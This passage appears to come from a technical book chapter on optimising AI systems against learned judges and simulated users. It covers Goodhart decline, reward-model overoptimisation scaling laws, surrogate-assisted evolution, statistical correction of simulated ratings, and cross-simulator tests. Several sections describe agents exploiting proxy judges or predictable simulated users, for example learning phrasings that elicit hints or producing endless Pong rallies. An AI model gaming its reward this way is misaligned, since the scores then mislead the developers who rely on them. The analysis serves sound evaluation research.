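Decline becomes possible when one of these assumptions fails. In the apology example, the relationship between score and rating is not a straight line. The errors may also have heavy tails, which makes extreme values far more common than in a bell curve. The highest of a million scores then probably belongs to an ordinary candidate with an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that, with such errors, true quality can fall back to its starting level as optimisation continues, even when the designer limits how far the software may move from its original behaviour. When the errors have lighter tails, true quality keeps rising.

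Ordinary noise can also cause decline if a search keeps replacing its current candidate. Suppose each generation proposes four variants, each truly 0.1 points worse than the current version, and each comparison has an independent error of 0.3 points. At least one variant will look better than the current version 84% of the time. If the search then accepts the variant that looks best, and makes new comparisons in each generation, it loses about 0.08 points per generation, or 1.7 points after twenty, even though it records every accepted change as an improvement.

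Hu and Tang found that harmful proposals are common. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks, and tested each rewrite on 600 questions not used for selection. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. In a pre-registered study, the final instruction scored higher on the questions used for selection than on the separate questions. The gap was 13 to 20 percentage points when selection used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

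The decline that Hu and Tang saw in early runs did not recur in the pre-registered ones. Their loops reused the same questions in every generation, so an instruction that had won by luck kept its inflated score and was hard to replace. They suspect that this protected the loops from some harmful changes, but perhaps also kept lucky instructions in place. A simulated rater's bias might have a similar effect, since it also persists from one generation to the next.

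In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue that as N grows, the expected true quality of the best of N switches between rising and falling at most once. They state this theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose people like only the candidates between the 50th and 60th percentiles of simulated score, and those between the 99th and 99.5th. The chance that they like the winner then falls from 12% for N = 2 to 5% for N = 10, rises to 24% for N = 100, and falls to under 1% for N = 1,000. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-N when average human ratings change direction at most once as the simulated score rises, as they do in the apology example. Otherwise, a designer who sees human ratings peak can't be sure that the peak is the highest one.

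### The 2022 experiment

By 2022 researchers had often seen learned judges' scores rise while quality fell, but measuring how quality changed throughout that rise would have taken too many human ratings. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced people with a "gold" judge, an existing learned judge with 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the truth.

The gold judge compared 100,000 pairs of replies and always preferred the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each small judge and used the gold judge to score the results.

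They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n replies and the small judge picks one, as in a single round of selection. In reinforcement learning, the small judge supplies the reward.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, the researchers used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, between the new distribution of replies and the original one:

KL = Σ p(reply) × log(p(reply) / q(reply))

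Here q is the original probability of a reply, p is the new one, and the sum runs over all possible replies. KL is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and large if the software often gives replies that were once very rare. If a chatbot used to offer a voucher 10% of the time and now does so 50% of the time, and its other replies keep their relative frequencies, KL is 0.5 log 5 + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.19 for n = 2, 3.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 60,000.

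The small judges' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and depend on the small judge and the method. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| Method | d at the peak | Gain at the peak |
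|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(a/b − 1) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |

For example, if a were 1 and b were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 and about 148 replies. The gain would be back to zero at d = 4. Under the reinforcement-learning curve, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the d of the peak, so the fall is more gradual. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is where the maximum occurs.)

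The term a × d is closely related to the selection formula. For large n, e(n) is roughly √(2 log n) and d is roughly √(log n), so the gain r × s × e(n) is approximately √2 × r × s × d. Gao and colleagues attribute the limited size of a to ordinary noise, which causes shrinkage. They attribute most of b, and therefore the decline, to replies unlike those the small judge was trained on.

One question in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 replies, the small judge gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 replies, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a sentence about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 replies, it scored a sentence about potholes highest, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The smooth curves appear only when the scores are averaged over many questions.

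The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimisation. More training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The reinforcement-learning formula predicts that retraining the judge k times at equal intervals would add b × d × log k to the final gain, if a and b stayed the same.

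This experiment measured disagreement between two learned judges. The gold judge made no random errors when it compared replies, and the experiment could not detect any difference between its scores and people's opinions. The curves show how a decline can develop, but a designer can't use their peaks to predict when people would start to object.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Several later studies found the same rise and fall with other measures of quality. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n selection on school mathematics problems at first raised the share of correct answers and then lowered it. The decline disappeared when the researchers lowered the scores of unfamiliar answers that the judge was uncertain about. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn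 from preferences without a separate judge, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in Gao's formula may not be essential.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward attainable at each KL and finds that best-of-n comes close to it, which helps explain the difference. Reinforcement learning had probably changed the replies in many ways that did not raise their score. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods, as Gao and colleagues warned.

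They had also found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true quality is normal with standard deviation s, people or a gold judge have made M comparisons, and each reply is relevant to a share p of prompts. No method of learning from the comparisons can then achieve an expected gain of more than

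s × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Past a certain point, a larger KL cannot help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which replies are best. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit slowly. If p is close to 1, going from a thousand to a million raises it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score from best-of-n rose almost exactly as √(log M). For the smallest judges, log M fitted nearly as well, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root specifically.

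The main revision to Gao and colleagues' findings is that the gold score need not fall much. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning with a *KL penalty*, which deducts reward for moving away from the original model. The gold score levelled off and hardly fell, even though 41 to 66% of the final gain in the training judge's score had no counterpart in the gold score. In one run, this share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs, and when they tried one, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The two results are compatible, since the gold score has little chance to decline if the search stops moving before or near the peak.

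Optimisation can do harm even when KL is small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% correct on 84 test questions within the first 10% of training, while its reward rose and KL was still below 0.01. The paper compares this to Gao's curve, but its three measurements show only a fall, which resembles the case in which optimisation does harm from the start.

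Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used actual human ratings to study the beginning of the curve. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and calculated how the average human rating would change if high-scoring items became slightly more common. For small amounts of optimisation, they show that

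gain ≈ A × d + B × d²

where A is √2 × r × s, the same coefficient that the selection formula gives. B depends on how human ratings behave among the high-scoring items, so two raters with the same correlation can produce different curves. A negative B means that the gain is starting to level off, but not necessarily that it will fall.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Including B reduced the prediction error by 6 to 34% compared with using A alone. They also trained a language model instead of reweighting existing items, using another learned judge in place of people. The gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved. They checked the formula only up to a KL of 0.10, but picking the better of two replies normally produces a KL of 0.19.

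## How a few human ratings and many simulated ones are combined

A developer who can't afford human ratings for every candidate can usually afford some. People can rate a few candidates during the search, so that the developer can update the simulated raters as new kinds of candidate appear. After the search, the developer can also use a small sample of human ratings to correct the simulated raters' average score for the final version.

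### Refitting the judge during the search

In evolutionary computation, a *surrogate* is a cheap model that predicts the result of an expensive fitness test. The expensive test may be a crash simulation or a person's opinion. A surrogate that predicts human ratings is a learned judge. *Surrogate-assisted evolution* alternates between the surrogate and the real test:

1. People rate some of the first candidates.
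2. The developer fits a surrogate to these ratings.
3. The search runs on the surrogate's scores for one or more generations.
4. People rate a few of the candidates that the search has produced.
5. The developer adds the new ratings to the old ones, refits the surrogate and returns to step 3.

Step 4 protects against the judge's errors on unfamiliar candidates. In the earlier apology example, the judge had learned only from short apologies and overrated the 180-word version by 1.6 points. Twenty conversations with customers are enough to reveal an error that large. A curve fitted to the old and new ratings together peaks near 100 words, so the search returns to shorter apologies.

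Yaochu Jin, a computer scientist who surveyed these methods in 2005, distinguishes two schemes for dividing the ratings between people and the surrogate. Under *individual-based control*, people rate some candidates in every generation and the surrogate scores the rest. Under *generation-based control*, people rate one whole generation, and the surrogate then scores the next several. The shop's 50-generation search would take 10,000 conversations with people instead of 100,000 if they tested ten of the 100 candidates in each generation, or all 100 in every tenth generation. With generation-based control, the shop would need to recruit customers only five times, but nobody would check the surrogate for nine generations in a row.

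If people rate ten candidates per generation, the shop must also decide which ten. Choosing the ten with the highest surrogate scores lets people catch candidates that the surrogate overrated by mistake, but they never see a promising candidate that it underrated. Ten random candidates would occasionally include one, but most of the ratings would go to mediocre candidates.

*Pre-screening* is stricter, because only variants that people have rated can become parents. For example, the search produces 100 variants, the surrogate discards 90, and people rate the other ten. An inaccurate surrogate may still discard good variants, but a bad variant can't become a parent unless people have rated it.

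The shop could also ask people to rate the candidates for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain. It can find them by fitting several surrogates to different random samples of the ratings and looking for the candidates on which the predictions differ most. Rating these candidates should improve the surrogate quickly, but some of the effort will go to odd candidates that would never have won.

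### Early trials in interactive evolution

In 1994, Shumeet Baluja, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem described what was probably the first experiment to replace the user completely. They trained neural networks on a user's preferences among computer-generated pictures, then let the networks guide the evolution of new pictures. They tried five network designs and reported shortcomings as well as successes.

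Later researchers still had the user judge solutions but tried to ask less of her. *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, a University of Illinois patent that dates back to a 2006 application, describes *active interactive genetic algorithms*. The user sees two solutions at a time and picks the better one or declares a tie. If she prefers A to B, C to D, and then A to C, her choices form a *partial order* because they rank some pairs but not others, such as B and C.

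To rank all the solutions, the program scores each one by the number of solutions it beats minus the number that beat it, whether directly or through a chain of choices. A beats three and loses to none, so it scores 3. C beats one and loses to one, so it scores 0. B only loses to one and scores −1, and D only loses to two and scores −2, so the ranking is A, C, B, D. If the user contradicts herself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the program drops the oldest of these choices.

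A *support vector regression* then learns to predict a solution's rank from its features, ignoring errors below a set size. The program searches for solutions with high predicted ranks and includes some of them in the user's next comparisons. After each round, it updates the order and refits the regression.

The developers report that users need to make 3 to 7 times fewer evaluations, but the evidence is thin. One inexperienced user did the experiment, with ten runs at each of eight problem sizes. The hidden problem was *OneMax*, in which solutions are strings of zeros and ones and the best is all ones. The developers compared her results with a theoretical prediction for an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm, which they did not test with users.

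OneMax also suits the method unusually well because each additional 1 improves the string by the same amount. A linear model fitted to mediocre strings therefore correctly predicts that strings with more 1s will be better. The developers rightly point out that averaging the ratings of the nearest known solutions cannot extrapolate in this way. But extrapolation would mislead a search for the best apology, because lengthening an apology stops improving it at 100 words.

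In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006) tested predictors on a real design task, a vibrating part for a micromachine. A fuzzy system, whose rules can be partly true, predicted the user's score correctly 77% of the time with only four rules. The researchers equate this accuracy with a 51% cut in human effort. They also trained four classifiers: nearest neighbours, two kinds of decision tree, and a support vector machine. These did well in validation but worse on the user test data, which the researchers attribute to users scoring designs very differently. A developer who wants a judge to work for new customers should therefore test it on people whose ratings weren't used in training, because results on further ratings by the same people could look much better.

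Several other claims in this field rest on simulated users. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, by Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, the user picks a favourite from a small subset of a large population, and the algorithm scores all the other solutions by their similarity to it. This needed a tenth of the usual evaluations, but the user was a program and the problem was again OneMax. The result is evidence that the search works with little information, but not that people find the work less tiring or choose consistently enough.

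Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) note in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* that people lose direct control when evolution runs for several generations on a model of their taste. The designer must also give the latest choices enough weight for the model to keep up with real changes of mind, but not so much that it follows every whim.

### The same loop in reinforcement learning

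Christiano and colleagues used the same loop in their 2017 experiments. While the software played and people compared video clips of its play, the researchers' program kept refitting the learned judge to all the comparisons so far. The software trained on the latest version of the judge, so it never had to wait for people to answer.

To choose pairs for comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained several judges on different random samples of the data. They drew a large number of pairs and sent people the ones on which the judges' predictions varied most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

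Asking for comparisons throughout training mattered more than choosing them cleverly. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. On the tennis-like game Pong, the software then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The researchers had used the game's own score to answer the comparisons in this test, so inconsistent human answers can't explain the failure. The judge had been trained only on early play, and had learned only part of what makes good play. Fitting a judge once and then letting it replace the user, as in the 1994 picture experiment, does not prevent this.

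### Correcting a simulated average

At the end of the search, the shop wants to know how customers will rate the winning version. It could try to improve the simulated raters until their scores can stand in for human ones. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) contrast this approach with *statistical calibration*, which uses human data to estimate and correct for a simulator's error without changing the simulator. Under stated assumptions, calibration gives valid results even with a poor simulator. The econometric paper *Large Language Models* (2024) similarly recommends using simulated subjects to amplify a human sample instead of replacing it.

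Suppose that 100 customers talk with the winning version and rate it, and that the judge scores the same 100 conversations. The judge also scores many further customer conversations that nobody has rated. The shop can then calculate

corrected average = H + w × (S_all − S_rated)

H is the average human rating, S_rated is the judge's average on the conversations that people rated, S_all is its average on all the conversations, and w is a weight. If H is 3.2, S_rated is 4.1, S_all is 4.2 and w is 0.9, the corrected average is 3.2 + 0.9 × (4.2 − 4.1) = 3.29. The correction raises the human average slightly because the judge scored the 100 rated conversations a little lower than the rest, which suggests that the shop probably drew a slightly worse sample than average. If the judge scored every conversation half a point higher, S_all and S_rated would rise equally and the corrected average would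 stay the same, so a uniformly generous judge does not bias the estimate.

Statisticians call the judge's score in this formula a *control variate*. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. It uses the same idea, with a weight of 1 in its original form, and also provides confidence intervals.

A weight of 1 can do harm. If human and simulated scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.3, the corrected average has 1.4 times the variance of the human average alone, even with unlimited simulated scores. The best weight is

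w = r × (standard deviation of human ratings / standard deviation of simulated scores)

where r is the correlation between the two scores of the same conversation. If n conversations have both scores and another N have only simulated ones, the variance at this weight is

variance = (t²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

where t is the standard deviation of the human ratings. The part before the multiplication sign is the variance of the human average alone. With nine simulated scores for every human rating, N/(N + n) is 0.9, so the shop already gets 90% of the possible reduction. With unlimited simulated scores, the variance is (1 − r²) times that of human ratings alone:

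| Correlation r | Human ratings needed for the same precision | Value of 100 human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 156 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 278 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |

In practice, the shop must estimate the best weight from the same human ratings, which introduces a small bias. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) shows that this bias shrinks much faster than the random error as the sample grows.

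The correlation in this formula is measured across individual conversations with a single version of the chatbot, whereas the one that determined the gain from selection was measured across the average scores of different versions. A judge that does well on one can still do badly on the other. Chaganty and colleagues found this with ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of the overlap between an answer and a reference answer. Its average scores for question-answering systems agreed well with people's, but its correlation with human ratings of individual answers by one system was only 0.31. Such a measure can help to choose between systems, but would save few human ratings here.

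Human inconsistency also limits r. Suppose half the variance in customers' ratings comes from real differences between conversations, and half from moods and personal standards that transcripts don't show. Even a judge whose ratings perfectly tracked the average opinion of each conversation would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with individual ratings. With that judge, each human rating would be as informative as two without it. The shop would still need human ratings because it can't know beforehand whether the judge's ratings are, for example, half a point too high.

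### What to pair when the conversations differ

The correction described so far assumes that the judge scores conversations with real customers. If the customer is simulated too, the human and simulated ratings come from different transcripts. The simulated customer may accept a voucher after two messages, while the real one argues for ten minutes.

Robotics has the same problem, since a real robot's attempt to pick up a cup never exactly matches a simulated one. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) therefore pair real and simulated trials that have the same starting conditions. They draw many real set-ups, each with its own objects and positions, then build and run a simulated copy of every one. They run real trials on only a random few of the set-ups. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a similar protocol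 for fine manipulation by robots.

The shop could do this with case cards. One card might describe a cracked kettle, a known order number and a customer who wants a refund. If the shop has 2,000 cards based on real complaints, it can run all of them with simulated users and ask people to act out a random 100. It then compares the human and simulated ratings for each of those 100 cards.

Without this pairing, the simulations contribute nothing. If people give an average of 3.2 and the simulated raters give 4.2, the shop can subtract the estimated bias of 1.0 from 4.2, but this only returns the human average of 3.2. The cards for the human conversations must also be a random sample of the full set. If people get the simple complaints and the simulated users get the rest, the shop will mistake the difference in difficulty for a difference between people and programs. The full set must also resemble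 what real customers complain about, because no calculation can correct for cases that are missing from it.

Pairing by case gives a weaker correlation than pairing by transcript. Suppose half the variance in ratings comes from the card and half from how a particular conversation happens to go. A rating from a perfectly realistic simulated user would then have a correlation of 0.5 with a human rating on the same card, and 100 human ratings would give as precise an estimate as 133 without simulation. Averaging many simulated conversations for each card would raise the correlation to 0.71 and the equivalent number of human ratings to 200, but it can't remove a bias on its own.

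A simulator can match the overall success rate of real interactions and still fail in different cases. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) pairs simulated and real episodes by user and task, then measures both whether success rates agree and whether the same interactions fail for the same reasons. A simulator reduces the number of human ratings needed only if its results agree with the real ones case by case.

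### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that in many evaluations of new language models, a judge can at most double the value of the human data. Their main theorem covers scores of 0 or 1 and assumes that the judge gives the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Under this assumption, r² cannot exceed one half, however many simulated scores are available. They also show that, for such scores, no other unbiased way of using the same random samples has a lower variance than the weighted correction.

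Under this limit, a judge that often agrees with customers may still not reduce the number of human ratings needed. Suppose customers consider 80 of 100 conversations successful, and the judge agrees with them on 80 of the 100. The judge is most useful if all 20 of its errors are successful conversations that it marks as failures. It then passes 60 conversations, and the squared correlation between its ratings and the customers' is 0.375, so 100 human ratings are as informative as 160 would be without the judge. A judge that passes all 100 conversations also agrees with the customers on 80, but it adds no information because its score never varies.

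If the model succeeds in a share b of cases and the judge agrees with the true score in the same share, the best possible factor is 2b, so it is close to two only if the model hardly ever fails.

Whether the premise holds depends on the task. It is natural in a multiple-choice exam, where the judge marks an answer by answering the question itself. If the new model is better at the exam than the judge, the judge is wrong more often than the model. A customer-service judge, however, only has to recognise whether the customer was satisfied, which doesn't require resolving the complaint. If a chatbot satisfies 60% of customers and the judge assesses 90% of the conversations correctly, 100 human ratings combined with the judge's ratings could be worth as many as 300 human ratings alone. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that larger savings are possible when judging a task is much easier than doing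 it, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

They tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which experts choose between chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B, on MMLU. It was often far below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. Using the judge's probabilities for the answers instead of its verdicts raised the factor a little. It slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was about five percentage points less accurate.

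### Savings in practice

Measured savings are usually well below these limits. In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers and combined them with automatic measures such as ROUGE. This reduced the number of human judgements needed by only 7 to 13%.

They found two causes, weak measures and noisy raters. When people rated a summary's overall quality, the random variation between raters was as large as the real variation between summaries. When the researchers had people edit each summary and scored it by how much editing it needed, the random variation fell to about a third of the real variation. In one comparison, the saving rose from 6% to 13%. But editing cost $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for rating, so needing fewer judgements did not reduce the total cost.

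Language models as judges have improved on this, but not greatly. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one language model's replies to another's. Ready-made judges saved up to 12.2% of the human comparisons, and judges fine-tuned on human comparisons of other models saved up to 24.8%. Since the saving equals r², these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50.

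A newer judge may not be much better at predicting individual choices. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68% of the time. If both options win about equally often, that is a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13%, close to what Zhou and colleagues got from ready-made judges. The paper therefore uses a classifier trained to find the comparisons on which people and the judge are likely to agree. Some of the disagreement may exist because people disagree with each other, and a better judge wouldn't remove that part.

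Badithela and colleagues report that their paired robot simulations reduce the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25%. In one of their examples, the simulator was so unlike reality that it brought no benefit.

Zhou and colleagues' saving depends only on r, so a developer can predict it from a few paired ratings before paying for the rest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) likewise calculates how many human ratings a study needs for a given precision when simulated ratings supplement them. It advises keeping expert ratings as the standard in areas such as safety and mental health, where the criteria involve value judgements.

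### Spending human ratings during and after a search

The judge's bias may differ from one candidate to the next, so the shop would need a separate human sample to apply the correction to each one. Even 25 human conversations for each of its 5,000 candidates would total 125,000, more than the search would have needed with people alone.

The correction is more useful for choosing between the last few candidates. Suppose the shop has 500 customer conversations left for two finalists, one of which is better by 0.2 points. With 250 ratings each and the earlier spread of 1.5 points, the shop would pick the worse version about 7% of the time if it used human averages alone. Adding many simulated scores from a judge whose correlation is 0.5 lowers that risk to about 4%.

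These final ratings should be new. Ratings from the search are usually a poor basis for the correction, because the search determined which candidates people rated, and a few lucky ratings may have put the winner ahead. The usual formulas also assume that the developer fixed the sampling plan beforehand. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to a case where earlier human choices determine which models people compare next. A developer without such a method can use part of the rating budget to refit the judge during the search and save the rest for a random sample of conversations with the finalists.

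## Experiments run entirely in simulation

Many published experiments use simulated raters both to train the software and to evaluate it. Without human ratings, they can't measure the sim-to-real gap, but they can reveal simulator exploitation if the evaluation uses a different simulated rater. In a *cross-simulator test*, a candidate trained with one simulated user talks with another that was not used in its training. Any part of the gain that disappears depended on behavior specific to the first simulated user.

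### Three simulated callers from the same recordings

In the early 2000s, researchers usually tested a trained dialogue system on the same simulated user that had trained it. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues showed in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005) that this could be misleading. They fitted three simulated callers, the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models, to 697 recorded dialogues between 97 people and four hand-written travel-booking systems. They then trained a new booking system with each simulated caller.

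The new system had to obtain the origin, destination, date and time of a one-way flight. Each of these four items could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. On every turn, for each item, the system could ask for it, confirm it explicitly ("You are flying to Boston, is that right?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning it, or leave it out. The system could not leave out all four, but it could also hang up, so it had 4⁴ − 1 + 1 = 256 actions and 81 × 256 = 20,736 combinations of state and action. A few rules excluded pointless actions, such as confirming a date that the caller hadn't given.

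The learning method was *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate Q of the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. After each turn, it updates the estimate for the action just taken:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next state)

Here r is the reward for the turn, α is a learning rate that falls from 1 towards 0, and γ was 0.9. Each action reduced the reward by one point, and a completed booking added 20. If the old estimate is 5, α is 0.1, and the best action in the next state is worth 8, the new estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 8), or 5.12. Each simulated caller supplied 100,000 training dialogues.

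For the evaluation, Schatzmann and colleagues awarded 25 points for each item obtained and another 25 for each item confirmed, and again deducted one point per action. A perfect system would score slightly under 200.

| System | Caller in the evaluation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written system | People in the recordings | 108.2 |
| System trained on the bigram model | Bigram model | 129.9 |
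| System trained on the bigram model | Pietquin model | 62.9 |

The system trained on the bigram model had learned to just mention an item in many states and wait for a reply. Callers in the recordings had often replied to turns that included such a mention, but the bigram model could not learn that a mention on its own might not get a reply. The Pietquin caller seldom replied when the system had the item right, so the system could spend several turns confirming items to a silent caller.

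Testing on the training simulator had made this system look 20% better than the best hand-written one, a highly statistically significant difference. A larger test would only have added dialogues with the same over-responsive simulated caller. The comparison was also uneven because the hand-written systems had been scored on dialogues with people.

The systems trained on the Levin and Pietquin models did well with all three callers. Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that software trained on a good user model also works well with other models. Their evidence is rather weak. All three systems scored about the same with the bigram caller, so it was unlikely to expose faults in any of them. The other two callers were closely related, because Pietquin had extended Levin's model to build his own.

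### Overfitting to a language model

Role-played simulators write far more varied messages than the callers of 2005, but a search can still adapt too closely to a single simulator. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on computer-generated tasks. An agent might have to book a business trip while obeying a rule that flights over $1,000 need a manager's approval. A program scores the agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state, so sounding helpful doesn't raise the agent's score. But the simulated user still determines what information the agent receives and when.

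The researchers trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter language model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. The two runs differed only in the simulated user's *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a language model chooses less likely words. The simulated user's phrasing was predictable at 0.1 and more varied at 1.0.

The agent trained at the low temperature learned faster and earned more reward in training than the one trained at the high temperature. It also continued to do well in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4.1 as the user, however, its score on shopping tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The results of the agent trained at the high temperature held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

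Zeng and colleagues suspect that the first agent had learned phrasings that made the predictable user give extra hints. They infer this from the scores, without analysing the conversations, so the agent may have learned some other habit that didn't work well with GPT-4.1. In either case, a developer who watched only the training reward would have kept the final version, although an earlier one did better with the other simulated user.

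A developer could use GPT-4.1 to decide when to stop training, but the optimiser's curse would then affect its scores, so a fair evaluation would need a third simulated user.

Zeng and colleagues' best agent succeeded on 79.5% of tasks in a standard customer-service benchmark, up from 40.7% before training. The tasks were new to the agent, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and evaluation, and the researchers did not test this main result with a different simulator. Several of the competing systems in their comparison were scored with GPT-4.1 as the user, so small differences between those scores and the new agent's mean little.

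### A panel of nine simulated users

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to build a better simulated user for training. They tested their agents with nine unfamiliar simulated users, because a test with only one may reflect that user's peculiarities.

They started by fine-tuning a language model on 21.2 million examples of what people wrote in conversations. They then used 2,155 conversations in which people had also explained why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. From these, the simulator learned to write a private thought before each message. Finally, reinforcement learning taught it 13 awkward habits that the researchers had found in the same conversations, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned. GPT-5.5 scored how well the simulator performed each habit:

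reward = (2 × exhibited + 1.5 × timing + naturalness + 0.5 × consistency) / 5

Consistency, which means keeping to the facts and rules of the case, makes up only 0.1 of the total score of 1. A simulated user could therefore ignore them and still score 0.9 by doing everything else perfectly. This could make a task impossible for any agent, for instance if a customer denies having an order number that the case says she has. In practice, the simulator's consistency hardly changed during training. A third of the practice cases involved no awkward habit, so that the simulator would remain cooperative when it was supposed to be.

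For the main experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with either GPT-5.5 or the new simulator as the user. The training covered five kinds of task, including travel planning and customer service, and the evaluation added three more. None of the nine users in the evaluation had taken part in training.

| Training | Average score with nine unfamiliar users |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as the user | 26.10 |
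| New simulator as the user | 29.54 |
| New simulator, with coaching | 31.09 |

The new simulator produced a better agent according to every member of the panel, by margins ranging from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margin was 4.25 points even with GPT-5.6, where one might expect training with the closely related GPT-5.5 to narrow the gap.

The averages include some losses. With Ditto-8B, another simulator built for the purpose, the score for persuasion tasks rose from 42.5 to 63.5, while the score for travel planning fell from 14.5 to 11.7 and the score for customer service did not change. The nine comparisons are also not independent, because the same trained agents talked with all the users. One unusually successful training run would have raised all nine scores.

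The coaching in the last row of the table uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a language model reads the thought that followed one of the agent's replies, along with the user's next message, and notes how the agent could have done better. The training program then calculates how likely the agent would have been to write each word of its reply with the note and without it. If D is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities, the word gets a weight of

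weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−5D))

A word that the note makes 20% more likely has a weight of 0.71, an unaffected word 0.50, and a word that the note makes 20% less likely 0.25. Training reinforces each word in proportion to its weight, in addition to using the ordinary reward. The agent never sees the notes during a conversation. Coaching improved the results with all nine users, although the gain with Gemini 3.8 Flash was only 0.21 points. Real customers don't supply a thought with every message, so this training would be hard to do with people.

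All nine users were language models. Phan and colleagues also compared simulators with human data, and theirs reproduced an agent's success rates with people more accurately than GPT-5.5 did. This is a reason to expect the training to help with people too, but the nine-user test cannot confirm it. A Berkeley study from the same year also tested agents across simulators, and then with 283 people.

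### Evolutionary search with simulated fitness

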